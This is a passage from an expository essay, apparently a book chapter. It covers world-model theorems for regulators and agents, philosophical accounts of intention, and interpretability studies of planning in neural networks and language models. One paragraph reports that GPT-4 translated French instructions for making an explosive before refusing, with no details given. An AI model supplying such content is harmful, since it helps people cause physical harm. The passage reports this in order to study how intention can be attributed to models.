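Here *ω* is the engine's speed, *n* the gearing between engine and spindle, *l* the length of the arms, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *r* a constant for friction. The first term swings the arms out, the second pulls them down, and the third damps their movement. The arms settle where cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*(*nω*)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, and at about 69 degrees when it makes 70. But the angle also controls the valve, which changes the engine's speed, so the angle and the speed constantly influence each other.

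Van Gelder concluded that talk of representation adds nothing to the equations. According to the psychologist Tonneau, van Gelder offered the governor as a machine without representations and suggested that cognition is more like such a system than a digital computer. He did not claim that the governor thinks. Three years later, *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) defended the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis.

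William Bechtel objected in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because the valve uses it to respond to the speed. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument, admits that Bechtel may have been partly right. Shea's account also supports his view, since the angle correlates with the speed and this correlation explains why the engine runs steadily. The angle can even be wrong, as when rust holds the arms down and the valve stays open as though the engine were running slowly.

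Even so, an angle that represents the engine's present speed doesn't predict what the engine will do next. The linkage is perhaps the nearest thing the governor has to a world model, because its proportions have to suit the engine. If the arms closed the valve too far for each degree they rose, the engine would lurch between fast and slow. So the governor's construction reflects something about how the engine behaves, although no separate part stores this.

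### What Conant and Ashby proved

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that is much weaker than its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were true, Watt's governor would be a model of the steam engine, and anyone who wanted a good controller would have to build a model.

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a heater has three settings and the weather is either freezing or mild. In freezing weather "high" brings the room to 20 degrees, and in mild weather both "low" and "economy" do. A regulator that chooses "high" in freezing weather and "low" in mild weather is perfect by this standard. So is one that chooses "high" in freezing weather and tosses a coin between "low" and "economy" in mild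 weather. Conant and Ashby exclude the coin-tossing regulator as unnecessarily complex, and prove that the response of any remaining regulator is a function of the system's state, so the same state always gets the same response. They call this relation a model.

The coin-tosser regulates the room perfectly, so the theorem does not cover every good regulator, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the function may be constant. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weather with the heater off, the simplest perfect regulator always leaves the heater off. By Conant and Ashby's definition, a switch stuck at "off" would therefore be a model of the weather, so the theorem does not require a regulator to predict anything. Their standard also rates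 a room that is always at 5 degrees as perfectly regulated, since that temperature is just as predictable as a constant 20.

### A thermostat with beliefs

Virgo and colleagues keep the slogan but change what it means to have a model. They ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a regulator as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them. They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines, which go through the same cycle at every step:

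- The agent's internal state *x* determines its action, *r*(*x*).
- The environment's state *y* changes in response to the action and produces a sensor reading *s*.
- The agent's internal state changes in response to the reading, to *u*(*x*,*s*).

An observer then specifies a good set *G*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. A regulating set *R* is a non-empty subset of *G* that the coupled system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

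Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. As a worked example, suppose it has only two states, ON and OFF, and the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 degrees or below, "warm" at 24 or above, and "middling" in between. A "cold" reading sets the thermostat to ON, a "warm" reading sets it to OFF, and a "middling" reading leaves it unchanged.

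If it starts ON at 25 degrees, the room warms to 26 and leaves the good set. But if it starts ON at 19 to 24 degrees, or OFF at 20 to 25, the room stays between 19 and 25 forever. These twelve combinations are the largest regulating set.

The observer can now turn the regulating set into beliefs. The belief that goes with each state of the thermostat is the set of temperatures that appear with that state in *R*:

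*ψ*(*x*) = { *y* : (*x*,*y*) is in *R* }

When the thermostat is ON, the observer says that it believes the temperature is between 19 and 24, and when it is OFF, between 20 and 25. To count as beliefs, these sets have to change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. Someone who knew that the room was between 19 and 24 degrees with the heater on would expect it to be between 20 and 25 a step later. If the sensor then read "warm", she could narrow this down to 24 or 25. The same reading turns the thermostat OFF, and the belief that goes with OFF is "between 20 and 25". That is vaguer than what she could work out, but it still includes every temperature she thinks possible. Virgo and colleagues allow for this by letting an agent forget. The other cases work as well:

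| State and belief before | Reading | Temperatures still possible | State and belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON, 19–24 | cold | 20 | ON, 19–24 |
| ON, 19–24 | middling | 21–23 | ON, 19–24 |
| ON, 19–24 | warm | 24–25 | OFF, 20–25 |
| OFF, 20–25 | cold | 19–20 | ON, 19–24 |
| OFF, 20–25 | middling | 21–23 | OFF, 20–25 |
| OFF, 20–25 | warm | 24 | OFF, 20–25 |

The general proof follows the same pattern. Because the system cannot leave its regulating set *R*, a temperature that goes with the thermostat's present state must be followed by one that goes with its next state, as consistent updating requires. Since *R* lies inside *G*, the attributed beliefs also imply that the room is in the good range. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way. Their proof is for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, but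 it doesn't require the agent to observe its whole environment. The proof also covers an animal that regulates its own body temperature, but the beliefs are still about the animal's surroundings.

Virgo and colleagues accept that beliefs and norms of this kind belong to the observer as much as to the agent, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, though they add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are really there. Once the thermostat has been running for a while, it goes through only eight combinations, ON from 20 to 23 degrees and OFF from 21 to 24. These also form a regulating set, and an observer who uses this smaller set can attribute more precise beliefs to the same device. The observer also chooses the good set. With a cooling unit in place of its heater, the thermostat fails by the original standard, but an observer whose good set is "20 degrees or below"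 can call it an excellent regulator that correctly believes the room is cold. Kolchinsky and Wolpert had the same difficulty when they left the viability function to the scientist.

The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief that the theorem allows an observer to attribute to it never changes, whatever happens around it. Virgo and colleagues doubt that anyone should take this interpretation seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and who needs those changes to solve the case. The thermostat, with its two overlapping beliefs, is much closer to the doorstop. On their account, machines like Brooks's robots, which seem to work without a model, do have one in the theorem's sense, but perhaps not a very interesting one. Brooks and van Gelder could accept that without changing their minds, because the model is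 derived from the system's dynamics and doesn't help explain them.

### A model recovered from choices

Richens and colleagues consider agents that, unlike a thermostat, can take on many different goals, and show that these agents' choices reveal a good deal about the world. In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and taking action *a* in state *s* leads to each possible next state *s*′ with some fixed probability *p*. They use "world model" to mean the full set of these transition probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

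The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes a series of operations, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Even with *δ* = 0, it can still fail through bad luck.

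Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can calculate an estimate *p̂* of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

For *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0, the bound is √(0.5/(*n* − 1)), which is 0.10 at *n* = 51 and 0.01 at *n* = 5,001. So the goals have to be about a hundred times as deep for the estimate to be ten times as accurate. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (*δ* = 0.9) on goals of depth 501 reveals the probability to within 0.10. For a rare event with *p* = 0.001, the bound at *n* = 51 and *δ* = 0 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the condition without having learned how rare the event is.

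### How either-or goals work

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on an outcome. Suppose a robot has a sticky drawer that opens on a given pull with probability 0.6, and an experimenter lets it choose between two goals. It can press a red button and then pull the drawer 25 times, in which case the drawer must open at most *k* times, or it can press a blue button and then make the same 25 pulls, in which case the drawer must open more than *k* times. Each pull takes two sub-goals, one to return to the closed drawer and pull it, and one to get the required result, so with the button press each goal has a depth of 2 × 25 + 1 = 51.

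The experimenter needs to see only which button the robot presses. When *k* is 14, the chance of at most 14 openings is about 0.41, so the best choice is blue. When *k* is 15, the chance of at most 15 openings is about 0.58, so the best choice is red. She raises *k* from 0 and notes where the robot switches, which gives her the median number of openings. Here the median is 15 out of 25, so her estimate is 0.6. If the robot's failure rate is above zero, it may choose the slightly worse button when the chances are close. It can then switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. She can repeat this for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents that can handle every goal up to depth *n*, but the proof needs only these goals, about one for each value of *k*.

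Now suppose the robot only ever has immediate goals, such as "have the drawer open after your next action". It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. If pulling the left handle and pulling the right handle are equally likely to open the drawer, always pulling the left one is optimal whether the chance is 1 or 99 per cent. The probability therefore can't be inferred from the policy, and Richens and colleagues prove that this holds for all agents with only immediate goals. A robot with a longer goal can use its first action to bet on something that happens later, but when the goal is immediate, the first action also produces the result, so it can't serve as a separate bet.

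### The experiment

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated an environment at random, with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities from each agent's choices alone, using a simpler set of either-or goals. The average errors included these:

| Greatest goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
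|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still worked well as long as the agents did well on average. Increasing the depth of the goals beyond about 50 made little difference, and most of the remaining error probably came from the agents rather than the method. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the table.

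However, these agents already had a world model. Each estimated transition probabilities from its training and used them to plan. The method had no access to those estimates, so the experiment is good evidence that choices can reveal a model that an agent has. It does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one, which is the more controversial part of the claim.

### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

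The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows which state it is in. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. If an agent may randomise, its failure rate has to be below one half. The reason is that tossing a coin between the red and blue buttons picks the better one half the time, and so gives at least half the best possible chance of success. An agent that always did this would have a failure rate of at most one half on these goals while revealing nothing about the drawer. Below one half, the experimenter can look for the value of *k* at which red becomes the more frequent choice. With *m* pulls, the error is then at most

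√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*L*/*m*) + 2*L*/(3*m*) + 1/*m*, where *L* = ln[ 2(1 − *δ*) / (1 − 2*δ*) ].

For *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0, this guarantees an error of at most 0.18 after 25 pulls, compared with 0.10 for an agent that never randomises. After 2,500 pulls the two bounds are much closer, at 0.012 and 0.010.

The same bound holds if the agent sees only part of its environment, or even if every state looks the same to it. Such an agent can still do well because the goals have no time limit. After pressing a button, it can move about at random until it has pulled the drawer often enough. It needs knowledge only for the first choice, which depends on which result is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the goals are about the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals were instead about what the agent observes, an agent to which everything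 looked the same could do perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. The result also might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals have a huge number of alternatives, since a drawer can open 15 times out of 25 in many different orders. Two alternatives are sufficient, such as "the drawer opens once" and "it stays shut twice in a row". If the second is the better choice, then *p* ≤ (1 − *p*)², which means that *p* is at most 0.38. If the second is changed to "it stays shut three times in a row" and the first is now the better choice, then *p* ≥ (1 − *p*)³, which means that *p* is at least 0.32. Together, the two choices place *p* between 0.32 and 0.38.

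### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent can't be built without a world model, but they acknowledge having proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, "not its specific use". A policy is a mathematical function from observations and goals to actions, and the theorem doesn't limit how a machine computes it. In principle, the machine could look up every answer in an enormous table. An experimenter could still work out from the table how often the drawer opens, even if the machine never used that frequency to choose an action, much as someone could work out the length of a lunar month from a printed tide table.

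A table of answers for every possible goal would be too large for any real machine. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible patterns of openings and failures in 25 pulls, and every collection of those patterns is a different goal. An agent that can handle them all must surely calculate its answers from something more compact, and the drawer's probability of opening is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a world model inside a very general agent, but it goes beyond the theorem, which needs only a few dozen of the goals, and a small table could hold the red and blue answers to those.

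To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it, as Li and colleagues did with probes and interventions on the Othello network. If the robot stores the drawer's probability in one place and calculates with it, changing that stored value should shift all its bets about the drawer together, whereas if it uses a table, changing one entry should alter only one answer. Richens and colleagues worry that tests like this are circular, because an agent that responds consistently to such changes must already have a causal model. The tests would be circular if researchers assumed this consistency, but they can check for it and may find that the answers do not change together.

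The two theorems of 2025 also rely on different definitions of a model. For Virgo and colleagues, a model is a way of reading the agent's internal states as beliefs about the current state of the environment. The observer must already know how the environment works, and the theorem applies to anything that regulates successfully, including a doorstop. For Richens and colleagues, the model consists of the rules by which the environment changes. An experimenter who doesn't know these rules can discover them from the agent's choices, but only if the agent can pursue varied goals over many steps. The thermostat and the governor have a model only in the first sense. The second sense is an advance on interpretation, because the estimate of the drawer's probability is right or wrong however anyone describes the robot.

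We learn little about misrepresentation from either theorem. If the robot were badly mistaken about the drawer, it would make bad bets, and the world-model theorem would no longer apply to it. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the robot acts well by the standards of its own model, and one can then recover that model, including its mistakes, with the same questions. But this variant assumes that the robot has a model. Virgo and colleagues allow the model that an observer attributes to the agent to differ from the real environment, but the observer then decides what the agent is mistaken about.

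Brooks's robots pursued a few built-in goals and could not take on new ones, so the world-model theorem doesn't count against them. It doesn't strictly apply to the booking assistant either, because the assistant's environment is neither finite nor fixed. But travellers do make the kind of request that the proof relies on, such as getting to Lisbon by noon on Tuesday, either on a direct flight that is often late or with two short connections. If an assistant chose well across thousands of such requests, its choices would reveal a lot about delays and missed connections, however it worked internally.

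Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what. Suppose a pump and its warning lamp are always on together. As long as nothing changes, that is all an agent needs to know to achieve any goal involving them. If someone unscrews the lamp, the agent also needs to know that the pump controls the lamp and not the other way round, or it will take the dark lamp to mean that the pump has stopped.

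## How beliefs, goals and plans combine into intentional action

The booking assistant could use a good world model to predict what would happen if it bought the Tuesday ticket, but it would also need a goal to decide whether to buy it. That goal has to combine with its beliefs to produce an action, and philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what "combine" means here.

### Causing an action in the right way

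On Davidson's account, Larry's belief and desire cause his trip to the barber and also justify it, though only in the sense of showing what he saw in it. In 1973 Davidson pointed out that a belief and a desire can justify and cause what a person does without it being an intentional action.

Donald Davidson gives the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his hands to open, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

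A causal chain can also depart from the agent's plan after the body has moved. In a case that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally and got the death he wanted, but not in anything like the way he planned.

So the belief and the desire have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. The usual proposal is that they must cause it through their content, so that if the content had been different, the action would have differed accordingly. Suppose a second climber lets go on purpose. If he had believed that only cutting the rope would free him, he would have reached for his knife, whereas the nervous climber's hands would have opened even if he had believed that.

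Christopher Peacocke, who developed a version of this proposal in 1979, also saw a difficulty with it. A neuroscientist might read a man's intentions and stimulate his nerves to produce exactly the movements he intended, yet it is doubtful that these movements would be the man's own actions. One could add the condition that the causal chain from intention to movement must not pass through someone else's decisions.

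Software can have deviant chains too. Suppose the assistant's file contains the note "Buy the Tuesday ticket", and the note makes the file one line too long. This crashes the booking program, and the crash makes it buy whatever is on the screen, which happens to be the Tuesday ticket. The note caused the purchase it describes, but a note about Wednesday would also have caused the program to buy the Tuesday ticket. This is easier to check in software than in the climber's case, because an engineer can edit the note and run the program again.

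### Settling what to do

People can decide on Monday what to do on Friday, and Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that beliefs and desires don't explain how they do it. A traveller may want to fly on both Tuesday and Wednesday, and compare the two options for a week. Once she intends to fly on Tuesday, the question is settled and she stops comparing. She then has to work out how to carry out her intention, including how to get to the airport, and rule out plans that conflict with it, such as dinner at home on Tuesday night. She keeps the intention unless she learns something that gives her a reason to reconsider.

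Creatures with limited time need intentions because they can't reconsider everything at every moment, and because other people have to be able to rely on them. Intentions are useful even when the options are equally good. A traveler who wants two flights equally can't choose between them on the basis of her desires, but she can simply decide to take one.

Bratman used these roles to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. Two bomber pilots plan to destroy a munitions factory, and both know that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. One pilot wants the children dead, to terrorise the enemy. If he learned that moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he would have to leave the troops where they were, because moving them would ruin his plan. The other pilot wants only to destroy the factory, so he could move the troops without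 giving up anything he intends.

Davidson had already moved partway towards Bratman's view. In 1963 he denied that the word "intention" refers to a separate state, but by 1978 he had accepted that it does, because someone can intend to do something and never take the first step. Bratman's view is more demanding, and it leaves a hard question about when persistence is reasonable, since a traveller who keeps to her plan after the conference has moved to Porto is only being stubborn.

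Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's idea into logic in 1990, under the title *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*. The choice is a goal, which they define by the futures that the agent has selected from those it thinks possible. The commitment is a rule about when it may give the goal up. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* when

- it believes that *p* is not true now,
- it has chosen that *p* be true later, and
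- it will not drop this choice until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

An agent intends an action *a*, then, if it has the persistent goal of doing *a* and of believing, just before doing it, that it is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. In Roderick Chisholm's well-known example, a nephew sets out to kill his uncle, is so agitated that he drives badly, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not believe that he was about to kill his uncle, so he has not carried out his intention.

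The rule about dropping goals also solves a puzzle that had troubled designers of planning programs. In the puzzle, a machine plans to rescue a girl who is tied to a railway track. Since it expects its plan to work, it predicts that she will be safe, concludes that she needs no rescuing, and drops the plan. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, the machine can't drop the plan at this point, because it doesn't believe that she is already safe. They called this commitment fanatical, and also defined a weaker version in which the agent may drop a goal once the reason for it has gone, so the traveller could cancel when the conference moves.

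The definition specifies when an agent may give up an intention but not when it should act on one. For example, an agent with a standing intention to tell the traveller about delays could wake her at three in the morning or wait until breakfast. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) criticises the whole tradition that grew out of Bratman's work for this omission.

### Would it have acted otherwise?

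In programs built on Cohen and Levesque's ideas, an engineer writes in the goals. Nobody writes goals into a neural network this way, so we need another way to find out what it intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test based on causes. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would have suited it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow, but she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. By this test, she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

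The test compares two expected values:

*E*[*U* | chosen action] ≤ *E*[*U* | alternative action, with the outcome fixed as the chosen action would have made it]

Here *U* is the agent's utility, a number for how good a result is by the agent's own standards. Suppose the booking assistant chooses as though having the traveller in Lisbon on Tuesday were worth 100 points and paying for a ticket took away 30. The flight operates nine times in ten, so buying the ticket is worth 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60 points, while doing nothing is worth 0. The purchase also takes the last seat, so another passenger has to wait until Wednesday.

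| What is secured anyway | Value of doing nothing | At least 60? |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller gets to Lisbon whenever the flight operates | 90 | Yes, so intended |
| Someone else gives the traveller a ticket | 90 | Yes, so intended |
| The last seat goes to somebody | 0 | No, so not intended |

The assistant intends the traveller to arrive and, as a means to that, to have a ticket. It doesn't intend to delay the other passenger, even if it knows that it will.

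When an agent has several reasons for an action, guaranteeing one of the outcomes it wants may not be enough to change its choice. Suppose Alice loses 30 points by giving money to a charity, but gains 20 points each from helping people, impressing her friends and getting a tax deduction. Giving is worth 60 − 30 = 30 points. If she would get one of these benefits even without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 20, so she would still give. If she would get any two, keeping it would be worth 40, more than giving. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good, and count every outcome in such a set as intended. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so Alice intends all three. She also starts to receive the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend this, because any set that includes it works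 equally well without it.

They add a similar condition about circumstances. A program that recommends videos may intend people to watch. But if a viewer falls asleep with the app running, and would have done so whatever the program showed, the program does not intend that viewing.

Courts make some of the same distinctions. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt an official, because this was his means to that end. The law is stricter about side effects. Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will. English juries may treat this as intent to kill, which lawyers call oblique intent. Ward and colleagues' test would not count the deaths as intended, so a court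 that wanted to hold a company responsible for its software would probably need a second test.

An observer rarely knows an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses optimally, however its environment is changed, and departs from its usual behaviour only for a definite gain.

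Ward and colleagues apply their account of intention most clearly to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its run. Another agent, trained with the coin in many places, changed course to collect it wherever it was. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent intended to get the coin.

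Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model. When they instructed it to make the user say "banana", it gave hints about yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had said "banana", but not when the user said "apple". In a less clear case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. They suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have registered what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or the extra sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Adding a sentence that secures an outcome may also affect a language model's response in other ways.

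Davidson's climber is a deeper problem for the behavioural version of the test. If the other man had already climbed down safely, the climber would have had no weight to be rid of, so he would not have had the dreadful thought or slipped. His behaviour changes when the outcome is already secured, so an observer using this version would wrongly conclude that he let go intentionally. Ward and colleagues' proof doesn't cover him, because his grip was not following an optimal policy, but the observer can't tell that from his behaviour. Ward and colleagues discuss Chisholm's nephew, and reach the right verdict because the nephew doesn't know who the pedestrian is. If he had recognised his uncle a second before his hands slipped on the wheel, he would have been in the climber's position. The test is therefore most useful for identifying which outcome an agent was after, when there is already some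 other reason to think it chose its action.

It also has little to do with commitment. Ward and colleagues treat the agent as choosing its whole policy at once, including everything it will do later, so they take persistence for granted. An assistant that held to a plan and one that worked out the same answer afresh every minute would get the same result. (In his thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes a graded alternative, with an "intention quotient" for use in working out responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.)

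### Habits and goals

The first CoinRun agent seems to have had a habit of running right. It learned this through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Engineers routinely call such systems agents, and Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that they are largely right to do so.

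Butlin thinks a system that learns to play a game has a minimal kind of agency, in which it acts for goals. Its moves affect its later situations, and it comes to make certain moves because of what they lead to over a whole game. A program that labels photographs, by contrast, produces one label at a time, and its labels don't affect which photograph comes next. Butlin makes a stronger claim about systems that also use a model of their environment to look ahead and compare the results of different moves. He thinks these are capable of something that deserves to be called acting for reasons.

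The distinction between goal-directed action and habit goes back to research on animals. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets somewhere else. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less, even though it no longer produced pellets during the test. They had combined their knowledge that the lever produced pellets with their new aversion to the pellets. Adams found that rats given much more training kept pressing as before, out of habit.

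Two ways of computing an action's value produce the same contrast. A habit learner stores a single number *V* for the lever and corrects it after each press, by a fraction *α* of the difference between the reward *r* and what it expected:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

If *V* is 10, *α* is 0.1 and the pellets are now worth nothing, *V* falls to 9 after one press and is still about 3.5 after ten. A learner that looks ahead multiplies the chance of each outcome by its current worth, and gets 0 before it has pressed the lever.

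This experiment closely resembles Ward and colleagues' test. Adams and Dickinson made an outcome worthless, while Ward and colleagues guarantee it, and in either case an agent that acts for the outcome should stop. The training method alone may not reveal whether an agent acts for an outcome or from habit, although model-free methods, which give the system no model of its environment, ought to produce habits.

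### Plans inside a network

Sokoban is a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. One type of model-free network plays it unusually well, and plays even better when given extra time before its first move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside one of these networks to find out whether it planned. They required a planner to form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence.

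Researchers trained linear probes on the activations of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They were far more accurate than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few moves, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

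The network might have forecast its own behaviour without using the forecasts to choose its actions. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they used patterns of similar size from untrained probes, and these results varied a lot between probes.

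| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Walking route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

A forecast is wrong if it disagrees with what someone does, whereas Anscombe's shopper is supposed to make his purchases match his list. When the researchers changed the network's internal state, its actions changed to match, so these states work much more like plans than like predictions. Unlike the nervous climber's mental states, they also influence action through their content, because the network takes the particular route that the altered state describes.

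The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of selected examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one. The experiment also doesn't test commitment. The researchers blocked off the short route again at every move, so nobody knows how long the network would have kept to the long one by itself. They also chose a favourable case, a grid puzzle played by a network whose internal layout matches the grid. They found similar signs in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether networks in general learn to plan. Still, one example is enough to show that model-free training can produce more than habits.

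A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one word at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, they found internal states that corresponded to possible last words, including "rabbit". Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that state, it wrote one ending in "habit". When they added a state for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", though this spoiled the rhyme. The planned word affected the words that came before it.

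*Where's the Plan?* (2026) addresses the same question, and distinguishes information about a plan that a model only contains from information that it uses. To test for use, researchers copy the activations at one point in one text into the model's processing of another, and see whether the later words change. According to the paper, earlier work had found such information in several models, but had not settled where in the processing a plan is located or whether that location changes. Larger models may plan more than small ones, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues.

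A plan for a rhyme has some of the features that Bratman described. It settles how the line will end and limits what can come before. But it is needed only until the line ends, whereas a person's intention to fly on Tuesday may have to last overnight. A language model keeps no activations from one task to the next, so its longer plans have to be written down.

### One booking, step by step

The booking assistant consists of a language model, a file, and software that connects them to an airline. At each step, the software sends the model the relevant parts of the file, the model writes text, and the software either saves that text or carries it out. Suppose a user asks the assistant on a Wednesday to book a trip.

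1. *Instruction.* The user writes, "Get me to Lisbon on Tuesday for under 200 euros", and the software saves this in the file. The sentence is the best candidate for a goal. Alone it would be as idle as a note on a refrigerator, and it guides anything only because the software keeps presenting it and the model has a trained tendency to do what such sentences ask. So the words belong to the file and the tendency to the model, but the goal belongs to the whole loop.
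2. *Stored plan.* The model writes, "Find direct flights on Tuesday, book the cheapest, send confirmation." The software saves this too. This looks like an intention, since it settles some matters and leaves others to be worked out. It lasts because the file does. The model contributes by not rewriting the plan each time it reads it.
3. *Tool call.* The model produces a search request for flights on 13 October. Nobody has written down that Tuesday is the 13th. If the assistant believes this, the belief is in the model, in whatever activations led it to write that date.
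4. *Result.* The airline's system replies that the direct flight is full and that a flight through Madrid costs 170 euros. The software adds the reply to the file. The sentence is now a candidate for a belief, provided that the model goes on to write what would make sense if it were true.
5. *Revision.* The model replaces "direct flights" with "the flight through Madrid", and the software books it. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the assistant has dropped one goal because it believes that it can't be achieved, and has kept the goal that the first one served.

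An engineer can test these assignments. If she deletes the plan file after the second step, the model will have to make a new plan, which may be different. If she instead replaces the model with another company's, the new model can pick up the plan where the old one left off. So the intention is more likely to survive replacing the model than deleting the plan. If she changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" throughout the file and the assistant buys a Wednesday ticket, then the file's content is guiding the purchase.

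Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with a failing memory can have some of his beliefs in a notebook, if he consults it as readily and trusts it as much as other people do their memories. By the same reasoning, the assistant's intention can be partly in a file. The assistant depends on its file even more than the man depends on his notebook, because he would still have plenty of other beliefs and plans if he lost the notebook.

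### Whether the written sentences are beliefs

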